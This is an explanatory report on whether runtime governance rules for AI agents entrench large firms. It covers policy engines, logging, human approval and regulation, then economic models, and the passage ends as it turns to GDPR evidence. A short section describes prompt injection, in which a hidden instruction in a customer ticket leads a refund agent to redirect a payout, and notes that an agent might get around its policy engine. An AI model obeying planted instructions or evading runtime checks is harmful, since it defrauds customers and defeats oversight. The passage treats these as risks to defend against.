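# Will Runtime Governance Requirements for AI Agents Entrench Large Incumbents?

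## What runtime governance requires, and what entrenchment would mean

Runtime governance consists of controls that act on an AI agent while it runs. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that plans and takes actions through tools, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. A runtime control checks an action before it happens, logs it, holds it until a person approves it, or stops it. Unlike testing before release, runtime controls operate for as long as the agent is in use. In 2026, public bodies in Europe, the United States and Asia published rules and guidance calling for such controls.

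Much of the resistance to runtime controls is economic. Start-up founders, some economists and some safety advocates fear that the cost of compliance will drive out small firms and leave the agent market to a few large ones. To judge that fear, one has to know what the controls consist of and which of them the law requires. One also has to know what it would mean for large firms to become entrenched, which is a stronger claim than that they are large.

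### A refund, step by step

A customer writes to an online shop that a €180 coffee machine arrived broken. The shop's AI customer-service agent reads the ticket, looks up the order in the customer database and decides to give a refund. To do so, it has to call the payment system, and in a fully governed shop several things happen before that call goes through.

The shop's systems first have to establish which agent is making the request. The fullest official account of this step is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, that a named person or department be responsible for the agent, and that all agent identities be kept in one central register. Permissions are attached to the identity. Under the principle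 of least privilege, the refund agent can use the order database and the refund function, but not systems it doesn't need, such as payroll. As a rule of thumb, IMDA adds that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If a support clerk may refund up to €200, the clerk's agent may refund no more than that.

Next comes a policy check. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, worked with banks and fintech companies to publish a design for one, called SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime). Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes its components. One matches the agent against its registry entry, and another holds the institution's rulebook. A "disposition engine" then compares the proposed action with the relevant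 rules and returns one of four results: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. MAS designed SAFR for financial institutions (Fintech News Singapore mentions trading orders and credit applications), but the shop's rulebook would work the same way. It would check that the order exists, that nobody has already refunded it, that the sum is under €200, and that the money is going back to the card that paid.

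If the engine escalates, a person decides. IMDA counts payments among the irreversible actions that may call for human approval, and describes a lighter option in which the agent asks only above a set amount. Firms need some limit of this kind because no support team can read every request. In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, sorts requests to its IT-support agent into tiers by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review them. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer signs off on the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

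The system logs every outcome. SAFR specifies an append-only record in which tampering leaves a trace. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose keeping enough for an auditor to reproduce the decision: the proposed action, the steps that led to it, the score it received, the intervention, and the version of the policy in force. Such a log is useful, but it is also a liability because it contains a second copy of the customer's details and complaint, which the shop must protect.

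Finally, the shop needs a way to stop the agent, for instance when it begins refunding orders that nobody placed. If the policy engine that controls the agent goes down, the shop must either halt all refunds or let the agent continue unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues accept only the halt wherever regulation requires a guarantee, so the shop also needs backup systems and monitoring for the engine. Their cost is easy to overlook when the requirements are listed as "check, log, approve, stop".

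### Rules that only a runtime check can enforce

Kaptein and colleagues argue that good testing and tight permissions are not enough because many violations consist of a sequence of steps that are each permitted. In one of their examples, an agent reads a database and then emails an outside address. It may need both permissions for its normal work, but the combination can leak confidential data. Nobody can inspect the sequence in advance, because the language model chooses the steps during the run and may choose differently the next time.

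The refund agent is exposed in the same way. Attackers can plant instructions in text that an agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection. Suppose the ticket contains a hidden instruction to change the customer's payout account, and the agent follows it and then issues the refund. The agent had permission for both steps. Telling the agent in its prompt never to obey text found in tickets makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

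Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0, 1]$$

Policy $j$ takes four inputs and returns the probability that the proposed action would violate it. $A$ is the agent and the organisation's records about it, such as its purpose and owner. $P_i$ is the path so far, meaning the $i$ steps the agent has completed on this task, with their inputs and outputs. $s^*$ is the proposed next action, whose result is still unknown. $\Sigma$ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents, which can include, for example, which agent has read which restricted data. The function must be deterministic, so that the same inputs give the same answer at audit as they did when the action was proposed.

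A policy against the payout trick returns 1 if $s^*$ is a refund and $P_i$ contains a change of payout account, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It ignores $P_i$, so it misses the change of payout account.

The authors give eight sample policies. Three of them (the agent's definition has not changed, its documentation is complete, and it is running within permitted hours) depend only on $A$, so the engine can check them once before the task starts. The other five need information from the run itself. This difference matters economically because a check at the start costs the same however long the task is, while the other checks recur with each action.

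When several policies apply, the engine combines their scores into the probability that at least one of them is violated:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_{j}\left(1 - \pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma)\right)$$

The organisation sets thresholds on $v_i$ that determine whether the engine lets the action pass, pauses to ask a human or add a hint, or blocks the task. The combined score rises as policies are added, a side effect the paper acknowledges. Twenty policies that each put the risk at 5% give a combined score of about 64%, which could stop a legitimate refund that no single policy would have stopped. The formula also treats the policies as statistically independent, though two rules about the same payment rarely are. An organisation therefore has to tune its rulebook as well as draft it, and tuning takes data from past runs, which a new firm has little of.

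The paper's central argument is close to a point of logic. If breaking a rule depends on an agent's earlier steps, detecting the breach requires a record of those steps, which exists only once the agent is running. The argument needs no experiment, and the paper reports none. It is much less certain that an engine of this kind works well in practice. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a Dutch company that is developing one, and by the paper's own account, Kyvvu's scores are not yet calibrated against real violations. An agent that can write and run its own code may also find a way around the engine.

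Not every agent needs the full set of runtime controls. IMDA advises firms to prefer hard limits built into the design. If the refund function can only pay the original card, the payout trick fails without anybody examining the path. A small firm can make its agent much safer by building it to do less, though it then sells a less capable product.

Small deployers may also be unable to check an agent's actions in advance, because doing so requires a point at which to intercept them. A shop that rents its agent from a vendor may get logs but no such point, and in that case, as Kaptein and colleagues note, it can detect violations afterwards but cannot prevent them. The vendor then partly decides which controls the shop can have.

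### What is binding in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding runtime rule. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover them. It also calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage".

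The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider builds a model or an agent and puts it on the market; a deployer uses the agent in its own work or offers it to its customers. As Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out, an agent that runs on another company's model involves two providers with different obligations, one for the model and one for the agent. A typical agent start-up is in the second position. The articles that matter most at runtime are these:

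| Article | Who must act | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider of a high-risk system | Build it so that it logs events automatically | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | Design it so that people can oversee it, intervene and stop it | same |
| 19 | Provider of a high-risk system | Keep the logs under its control, for at least six months | same |
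| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep logs, suspend use if a serious risk appears | same |
| 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale | same, in effect |
| 50 | Providers and deployers of certain systems, high-risk or not | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI; mark or disclose certain AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |

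The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. The postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 72, so the article will have little effect before the new dates. The Omnibus also extended some relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

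One transitional provision directly affects incumbents, meaning established firms with a large share of a market. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new obligations, unless it significantly changes the design after that date. This favours firms that reach the market first, but the advantage may not last long for agents, because providers constantly revise prompts and add tools.

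The coffee-machine refund probably falls outside all of this. Nannini and colleagues classify a customer-service agent that processes refunds as subject to Article 50 and the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. It becomes high-risk only if the shop connects it to decisions on credit or insurance, whereas a recruitment agent that ranks CVs is high-risk from the start. The heaviest duties will therefore fall on providers and deployers in certain fields, so anyone predicting that the AI Act will reshape "the agent market" needs to specify which part.

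The detailed requirements for high-risk systems are also unsettled. Technical standards are supposed to translate the Act's articles into specifications, but in spring 2026 the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still a confidential working draft. Nannini and colleagues do conclude from the text of the Act that a high-risk agent does not currently meet the requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. A large compliance department would not by itself make such an agent compliant.

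The transparency duties are in force. The Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) two weeks before the duties took effect, and the grace period for older systems to start marking generated content ended on 2 December 2026. Telling customers that they are talking to a machine is a light requirement compared with the controls in the refund example.

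In the United States, AI agents are governed mostly by general law. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) calls the law on agents unsettled but expects courts to hold the company behind an agent responsible. It also notes a California statute that bars defendants from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm. The New York and Illinois laws listed as enacted in Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) deal with the safety of AI models and the duties of their developers, so they are not aimed at a shop that uses an agent to handle refunds.

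The federal government's contribution is advice. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), such as what data an agent's identity should contain and how to revoke its keys. By August, NIST staff were arguing that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. Booth (2026) continued that series in late October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. These are blog posts and aren't binding, though NIST's advice tends to appear later in contracts and audits.

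In the same month, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are much like the controls in the refund example. They include least privilege, network access through a monitored gateway, automated enforcement of a control policy, and a means to block or terminate an agent quickly. The agencies address them mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say they may also apply to deployers. The organisations that train or evaluate such agents are mostly large laboratories, so here the more demanding advice goes to the bigger firms.

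Singapore has written the most about runtime controls but has made none of it compulsory. MDDI, the ministry that launched the IMDA framework in January, presented it as guidance in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). SAFR has even less legal force. Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate either.

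China is harder to classify. On 8 May 2026 three agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued implementation guidelines for AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026) lists technical infrastructure, standards and security among their aims. Chinese documents of this type guide ministries and industry but rank below the "measures" that bind companies directly. Binding measures on a related subject took effect on 15 July 2026, but Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* shows that they cover companion-type services rather than agents in general.

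Voluntary guidance can still burden start-ups. IMDA tells deployers to ask their vendors for per-agent identity tokens and logs of tool calls, and to look elsewhere or restrict the agent if the vendor cannot supply them. A start-up whose customers follow that advice has to comply or lose the sale. In a KPMG survey that Kaptein and colleagues cite, 75% of leaders at large enterprises named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, by default confines the agents embedded in its suppliers' software to each supplier's own system. This is sensible containment, but it disadvantages a newcomer whose selling point is an agent that works across all those systems.

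### The claim, and how one would test it

The fear that these rules will entrench incumbents is best read as a chain of four claims: the rules cost money, the cost burdens small firms more than large ones, that burden causes small firms to leave the market or never enter, and the leading firms become harder to displace as a result.

Each claim can fail while the one before it holds. The rules' cost is only what they add to what firms would have spent anyway, and a business that is liable for its agent's mistakes has reason to keep logs even if no regulator requires them. The burden on small firms depends on whether the cost is fixed or grows with use, as a charge for each action does. A hypothetical compliance programme with a fixed cost of €300,000 would absorb 30% of the revenue of a firm that earns €1 million, but 0.03% of the revenue of one that earns €1 billion. A firm under strain may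 raise prices, narrow its product or buy its controls from a specialist before it leaves the market. Even when firms do leave, the leaders gain lasting protection only if some of the firms that left, or that never entered, would have become serious rivals. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would hold together about 24% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why good evidence for the first one or two claims does not settle the question.

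The last claim is about entrenchment, which people often confuse with concentration. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or use. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms:

$$HHI = \sum_k s_k^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration runs from near 0, for a market with many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Four firms with 25% each give 2,500, and one firm with 70% and three with 10% each give 5,200. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies treated markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

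Entrenchment means that today's leading firms become harder to displace, and stay that way. A market can be concentrated without being entrenched if, for example, the firm with a 70% share was unknown three years ago and could lose its lead just as fast. Entrenchment can also occur without a rise in concentration. If a rule deters every new entrant from a market where the leaders' shares would otherwise have eroded, the HHI stays flat, and an analyst who looks only at that index will miss the entrenchment that the rule's critics feared.

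Very small firms also have almost no effect on the index. If a hundred start-ups that together hold 1% of a market with an HHI of 4,000 all close, and the remaining firms take over their sales in proportion, the index rises to only about 4,080. In a young industry, where one of those start-ups may be the future challenger, figures on entry, investment in new firms and how often the leaders change are likely to be more informative than the HHI.

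Even a clear rise in any of these measures would not show that regulation caused it, because markets for new technology often concentrate without regulation. Economists therefore look for a natural experiment, which uses an outside event, such as a law that covers only some firms, to estimate cause and effect. If the number of new firms falls by 12% where the law applies and by 4% in a comparable market where it does not, the estimated effect of the law is a reduction of 8 percentage points. This estimate assumes that both markets would have changed by the same percentage without the law, and it will be wrong if the law also changes how the uncovered firms behave.

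No one can yet run that comparison on the AI Act's logging and oversight duties, because the first of them start in December 2027. For now the evidence must come from older rules, chiefly on privacy and financial reporting, and it applies to agents only to the extent that the compliance costs are similar. Those rules mainly govern how a firm handles data and keeps its books, while runtime governance also requires systems that work while an agent is processing each refund.

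## What economic theory predicts about compliance costs and firm size

A compliance cost changes the number of firms in a market by changing how much each must sell to break even. The size of the change depends heavily on whether the cost is fixed or grows with use. Economists usually show this with a model that goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot's work of 1838, in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

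### Nine firms or four

Suppose that any firm may enter the market, that all firms are identical, and that they sell the same thing, say resolved customer tickets. The more tickets they offer between them, the lower the price:

$$P = a - Q$$

Here $Q$ is the total number of tickets and $a$ is the price at which nobody would buy. Resolving one ticket costs a firm $c$. Each firm also pays a fixed cost $F$ to be in the market at all, however much it sells. Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, works out what happens when $n$ firms enter and each picks its best quantity given what the others sell. Each sells $(a-c)/(n+1)$ tickets and earns, before paying the fixed cost,

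$$\pi(n) = \left(\frac{a-c}{n+1}\right)^2$$

This profit shrinks with every new entrant, because more firms share the market and the price drops too. Firms keep entering until the profit only just covers $F$. Setting $\pi(n) = F$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{a-c}{\sqrt{F}} - 1$$

If $a-c$ and $F$ are both 100, nine firms enter. Suppose one rule adds 300 to every firm's fixed cost, which raises $F$ to 400. A second rule instead adds 10 to the cost of each ticket, which lowers $a-c$ to 90 and leaves $F$ at 100.

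| | Firms | Tickets per firm | Total tickets | Price above the original unit cost | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 9 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 1,111 |
| 300 more per firm | 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 2,500 |
| 10 more per ticket | 8 | 10 | 80 | 20 | 1,250 |

With these numbers, customers pay the same price and buy the same quantity under both rules, but the fixed cost removes five firms and the per-ticket cost removes one.

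In the formula, the effect of a compliance cost also depends on its size relative to the other fixed costs of the business. If an agent costs €2 million to develop and launch, the hypothetical €300,000 programme from the previous section raises $F$ by 15% and lowers $n+1$ by about 7%. If the agent costs €100,000, the same programme quadruples $F$ and halves $n+1$. The rule therefore deters entry most for the agents that are cheapest to build, where entry would otherwise be easiest.

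Market growth has the opposite effect. In Polo's version, $n+1$ doubles when the number of customers quadruples. If a rule quadrupled fixed costs while the market also quadrupled in size, there would still be nine firms and an HHI of 1,111, but without the rule there would have been nineteen firms. A steady number of firms in a fast-growing industry is therefore poor evidence that a rule did no harm.

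The effects of a fixed cost hold well beyond this example. Corchón and Fradera, in *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium*, prove for a broad class of demand and cost functions that a higher fixed cost never increases the number of firms or total output, and never makes the remaining firms smaller. They find no such general result for unit costs. A change in unit costs or demand affects both how hard firms compete and how much profit is available, and in one of their examples fewer firms survive even though demand grows. A per-action cost may therefore reduce the number of firms, as in the simple case where nine fell to eight, but it won't necessarily do so in every market.

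In this model, having fewer firms is not bad in itself, because every firm that operates adds another fixed cost. If $F$ stayed at 100 and only four firms operated instead of nine, the combined gain to customers and producers would rise from 4,050 to 4,400, despite the higher price. A rule that cuts the number to four by quadrupling the fixed cost more than cancels that saving, and the combined gain falls to 3,200, before counting any harm the rule prevents. The per-ticket rule leaves eight firms and also gives 3,200, so the model does not favour eight firms over four when the price is the same. Any reason to prefer eight has to come from outside the model, such as the chance that one of the missing firms would have built something better.

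A more serious gap here is that the model's nine firms are identical, with no incumbents or start-ups among them, so it predicts that fewer will survive but not which ones. Polo defends this as a long-run assumption, arguing that barriers to using the best technology tend to fade, and notes that economists who study how established firms shut others out use models in which the established firms move first. Free entry also drives profit to zero before and after the rule (the four survivors each earn 400 and pay 400), so none of the survivors had a reason to lobby for it.

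### When a large firm gains from a rule that burdens it

In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1965, a small coal operator alleged that the miners' union and the large operators had agreed on wages meant to drive small mines out of business. In 1968 the economist Oliver Williamson suggested why large operators would want to pay higher wages. He argued that an industry-wide wage raised the costs of small mines more, because they relied on labour while the large ones relied on machines. If wages are 60% of a small mine's costs and 30% of a large one's, a 10% raise increases the small mine's costs by 6% and the large one's by 3%.

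Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, turned this into a general theory. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. When the fringe's costs rise, it supplies less, the price goes up, and the dominant firm collects the higher price on everything it sells. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost does. Rivals don't have to leave the market, and the dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first, as it would if it tried to bankrupt them by cutting prices. Salop and Scheffman mention a mandatory product standard as something that may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that pushes for it.

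From their equations one can work out how far the price rises when the dominant firm holds its output steady:

$$\Delta p = \frac{\Delta MC_{fringe}}{1 + \dfrac{\varepsilon}{(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_s}}$$

$\Delta MC_{fringe}$ is the rise in the small firms' cost of one more unit, and $\sigma$ is the dominant firm's market share. $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and $\varepsilon_s$ how strongly the small firms expand. Suppose a logging rule adds 10 cents per ticket to the small firms' costs, the dominant firm has half the market, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon_s$ is 1. The price rises by 5 cents, and the dominant firm profits from the rule if its own average cost rises by less than that. If customers cut back more strongly, with $\varepsilon$ at 2, the price rises by only 2 cents. This sensitivity to price could matter a good deal for AI agents,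 since a shop that finds them too expensive can often return to human staff.

A dominant firm has less to gain from burdening small rivals when its own market share is larger, which critics of big firms may not expect. With a 90% share and $\varepsilon$ back at 0.5, the price rises by less than 2 cents, because the fringe is too small for the burden on it to move the market much.

In the usual models, no firm benefits from a rule that adds the same amount to every firm's unit costs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a profit formula for firms that use a common AI model and compete on quantity. The formula implies that when two firms sell nearly identical products, a firm gains from a rule only if the rule adds more than twice as much to its rival's unit cost as to its own. With ten firms, a firm gains if the rule adds 11% more to each of the other nine firms'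 unit costs than to its own. Both figures assume that the number of firms stays the same.

Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that a firm can, however, gain from an increase in fixed costs that is as large for it as for its rivals, or larger. In the ticket market, two firms would earn 1,111 each before fixed costs, and a single firm would earn 2,500. If the fixed cost $F$ is 700, two firms operate and each keeps 411. If a rule then raises $F$ to 1,200, two firms can no longer cover it, so one leaves. The survivor's profit more than triples to 1,300, even though it pays 500 more in fixed costs.

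Their general condition is that profit per firm be convex in the number of firms, which means that each exit raises the survivors' profits by more than the one before it. Most standard models of competition among a few firms have this property. The gain is small in a crowded market and large in a concentrated one. Going from nine firms to eight, for example, raises each survivor's profit before fixed costs from 100 to about 123. In the two-firm example, however, a rule that took $F$ above 2,089 would leave even the monopolist worse off than before.

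The less efficient firm can be the one that survives. In a variant where $a$ is 100 and fixed costs start at zero, a firm with a unit cost of 23 can increase its profit from about 560 to about 602 by raising fixed costs just enough to drive out a rival with a unit cost of 17. This works only if the rival believes that the less efficient firm will stay regardless. Hviid and Olczak derive that belief from the fact that no firm would raise its own costs and then quit. In practice, a large cash reserve may be more convincing evidence that the firm will stay.

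A large firm stands to gain from a rule that burdens it if it expects to stay in the market and the rule either raises its rivals' unit costs sufficiently more than its own or imposes a fixed cost that drives some of them out. It gains more if customers have few substitutes. The gain lasts, and the firm becomes entrenched, only if no new firms replace those that left.

### Who asks for the rules

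In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries not only benefit from regulation but generally acquire it, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Cash subsidies from the state are less attractive to an industry because every new entrant will claim a share. Control over entry keeps the benefit with existing firms, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek it. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

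Industries can get such rules past a majority that loses from them because each voter loses too little to have reason to study the matter, while the firms have a great deal at stake. The rules need not mention entry. Texas and Louisiana, for example, capped truck payloads at 7,000 pounds on routes that served two or more railway stations, where trucks competed with trains, and at 14,000 pounds on routes that served only one.

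Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, add the grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a new requirement and so raises the relative cost of being new. The AI Act's transitional provision for high-risk systems already on sale works partly this way. They also give good reasons to doubt Stigler's theory. Industries often fight costly regulation and lose. Within a decade of Stigler's article, the United States had begun to deregulate airlines and trucking, industries with the sort of entry controls he had treated as typical. His main statistical evidence, that states with longer rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, could also arise without industry influence, because thinly populated states have long rail hauls and less to fear from heavy trucks.

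Stigler also saw that politics can favour small firms. A firm's influence in an unregulated industry depends on its output, but small firms have more influence in a legislature than their output would suggest. When the US government allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily consumption, and larger refiners received a smaller percentage. The relief for small firms in the EU's Digital Omnibus fits this pattern.

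A milder version of this theory is perhaps the most useful for judging agent rules. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), accepts that a rule may do good on balance and still weaken competition. His examples include the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, whose costs established companies bear more easily than small innovators. On this view, a rule can hurt small firms even if nobody has captured the regulator. A large firm's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence by itself of the firm's motives, because the firm may expect to gain from its rivals' costs or may simply think the rule is sensible.

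### How a rule can help small firms

A compliance cost can also help a firm enter a market. Suppose a shop would pay €100 a month for a reliable refund agent and €20 for an unreliable one, and half of the start-ups selling agents are reliable. If the shop cannot tell which half, an agent from an unknown start-up is worth about €60 a month to it. A reliable start-up with monthly costs of €70 therefore makes no sale, while an incumbent with a track record can charge up to €100. If the start-up can get a certificate that unreliable firms cannot obtain, and this adds €15 a month to its costs, it can also charge up to €100 and cover its new costs of €85. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that occupational licensing, which Stigler saw as a barrier to entry, may correct this kind of gap in customers' knowledge.

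The example depends on unreliable firms being unable to get the certificate. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI vendor that chooses how open to inspection it will be and how much to spend on preventing harm. The vendor does only enough to meet the visible requirement for winning the contract. In their worked example, with high switching costs and no independent audit, the vendor's effort to prevent harm is 0.23, while the best level for society is 0.60. Independent audits combined with lower switching costs raise it to 0.60. If a certificate tests only paperwork, unreliable vendors will hold it too, the shop's estimate will return to €60, and the honest start-up will have an extra €15 in costs without any advantage, because buyers would go back to choosing the name they know.

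Small firms can also avoid the fixed cost of building controls by renting them from a specialist supplier. In the earlier example, a rule that adds 300 to each firm's fixed cost leaves four firms in the market. If a supplier builds the controls once and rents them out at 10 per ticket, the market has eight firms, as in the last row of the table above. The supplier takes in 800, while four firms that each built their own controls would have spent 1,200 in total.

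The fee still leaves small firms at a disadvantage. Building in-house is cheaper above 30 tickets, and a firm that sells 300 pays 1 per ticket while its small rivals pay 10. Salop and Scheffman's dominant firm exploits this kind of gap. Tsoy's model shows that a charge per use reduces how much firms sell, whereas a flat subscription does not. But a flat subscription is also a fixed cost, though smaller than the cost of building in-house, so it brings back some of the pressure toward fewer firms. The supplier may also compete with its own customers. A model provider that sells agents and rents out the controls that other agents need could raise its rivals' costs by raising the price of those controls.

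### When scrutiny falls on the leader

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) makes the most developed argument that safety pressure helps newcomers. It argues that a well-known company has more to lose from a scandal, and so cannot use all of its data to improve performance. This is a response to the common worry that whoever has the most data will have the best AI model and that nobody will catch up.

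In the model, an incumbent and an entrant each receive a set of unlabelled examples. Each input has one answer that maximises performance and another that maximises safety, and the two partly conflict. Each company labels a fraction $\alpha$ of its examples with the high-performance answer and the rest with the safe answer, then fits a linear regression to the whole set. A company suffers reputational damage if its safety violations exceed a limit, which is stricter for the incumbent. The aim is to find how many examples the entrant needs for its product to perform at least as well as the incumbent's.

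Even against an incumbent with infinite data, the answer is a finite number. Infinite data removes the incumbent's statistical error but not its compromise. The fitted model lands between the two ideals, and its performance loss is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 L^*$$

where $L^*$ measures how far apart the ideals are. If the safety limit forces the incumbent to set $\alpha$ at 0.8, it is stuck with a loss of 4% of $L^*$ forever. An entrant with no safety limit uses only high-performance labels, and its loss falls towards zero as its data grows, roughly as $N^{-\nu}$. At some point the two losses cross.

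How soon they cross depends heavily on the incumbent's burden. Jagadeesan and colleagues set $\nu$ at 0.34, an estimate for real language models. At that value, if the incumbent's burden eased from $\alpha = 0.8$ to 0.9, the entrant would need about 59 times as much data, ignoring constants that the theorem leaves unspecified.

When the incumbent's dataset is finite, the amount of data an entrant needs grows as the size of that dataset raised to the power $c$. While the incumbent's dataset is small, $c$ is 1 and the entrant has to match it example for example. Over a middle range, $c$ drops to 0.75, so a tenfold increase in the incumbent's data multiplies the entrant's requirement by only about 5.6. Beyond that range, $c$ is 0 and more data gives the incumbent almost no further protection.

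These results come from the difference between the two firms' safety limits. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that when the entrant has a limit of its own, its data requirement stays finite only if that limit is looser than the incumbent's. The requirement rises steeply as the limits converge. Halving the difference between the losses that the two firms could reach with unlimited data multiplies it by about 8 at first and later by 15 or more. A rule that holds everyone to the same standard therefore removes the entrant's advantage. Preserving that advantage also has a drawback, because the entrant gets in by being less safe, and Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom.

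The model is about training and only partly applies to runtime controls. Human approvals and blocked actions do make an agent slower and less capable, so a famous provider that sends more refunds to human reviewers may lose customers to a newcomer that sends fewer. An append-only log hardly affects performance, so the mechanism barely applies to it. The assumption that small firms face less scrutiny is also doubtful when the buyers are businesses. The public may ignore an obscure start-up, but a bank's procurement team may well ask it for more evidence than it asks of a household name. Finally, the model covers only whether a newcomer can enter the market, not whether it survives.

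### Facts that would separate the predictions

These theories disagree about things that one can measure, at least once a rule is in force.

| What to measure | Points towards entrenchment | Points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance cost compared with the other costs of launching an agent | Large | Small |
| Compliance cost per action | Much higher for small firms | Similar at all sizes |
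| New firms, compared with a similar market without the rule | Fewer, and the gap lasts | No lasting gap |
| Firms that leave | Growing firms with good products | Firms with weak or unsafe products |
| Sales by unknown firms after certification | No change | A clear rise |
| Suppliers of ready-made controls | Few, or rivals of their own customers | Many and independent |
| Enforcement and buyers' demands | The same for all, or tougher on newcomers | Tougher on the largest firms |

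The level of incumbents' profits is a poor measure of entrenchment, because firms can earn substantial profits even when others are free to enter. Corchón and Fradera calculate how much each firm can earn, after all costs, before another finds it worthwhile to enter. In their example, the limit as a fraction of the fixed cost is $2/n + 1/n^2$, where $n$ is the number of firms, so four firms could each earn up to 56% of their fixed cost without attracting a fifth. The change in incumbents' profits when a rule is introduced is more informative. It should be close to zero with free entry and identical firms, while a firm that benefits from its rivals' costs should become more profitable even as its own compliance costs rise.

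Timing complicates all these comparisons because free-entry models describe where a market settles in the long run, and small firms may close well before suppliers of ready-made controls appear or buyers learn to trust a certificate. Counting firms one year after a rule takes effect could capture the exits but miss later entrants.

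## Evidence from GDPR: vendors, apps, investment and profits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It applies to firms in the EU and firms elsewhere that target people there. These firms must keep records of how they use personal data, secure it, report breaches, and answer customers' requests to see or erase their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* that these duties bring both fixed and variable costs. A data protection officer may cost the same however much data the firm holds, while the cost of answering customers' requests grows with the amount of data.

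The GDPR is an imperfect natural experiment because its effects extend beyond Europe. American websites with European readers have to comply, and some sites with no European readers changed their practices anyway, so researchers struggle to find unaffected firms to use as a control group. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviews the field and reports that most studies, though not all, document harm to firms. He lists the lack of a control group among the main difficulties, along with uneven compliance and enforcement.

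### What websites did in the week of the deadline

News sites usually hire technology vendors to sell their advertising space, count their visitors and host their videos. When a page loads, the reader's browser contacts each vendor's servers. Software can record these contacts, so outsiders can see who supplies whom, which is unusual in any industry.

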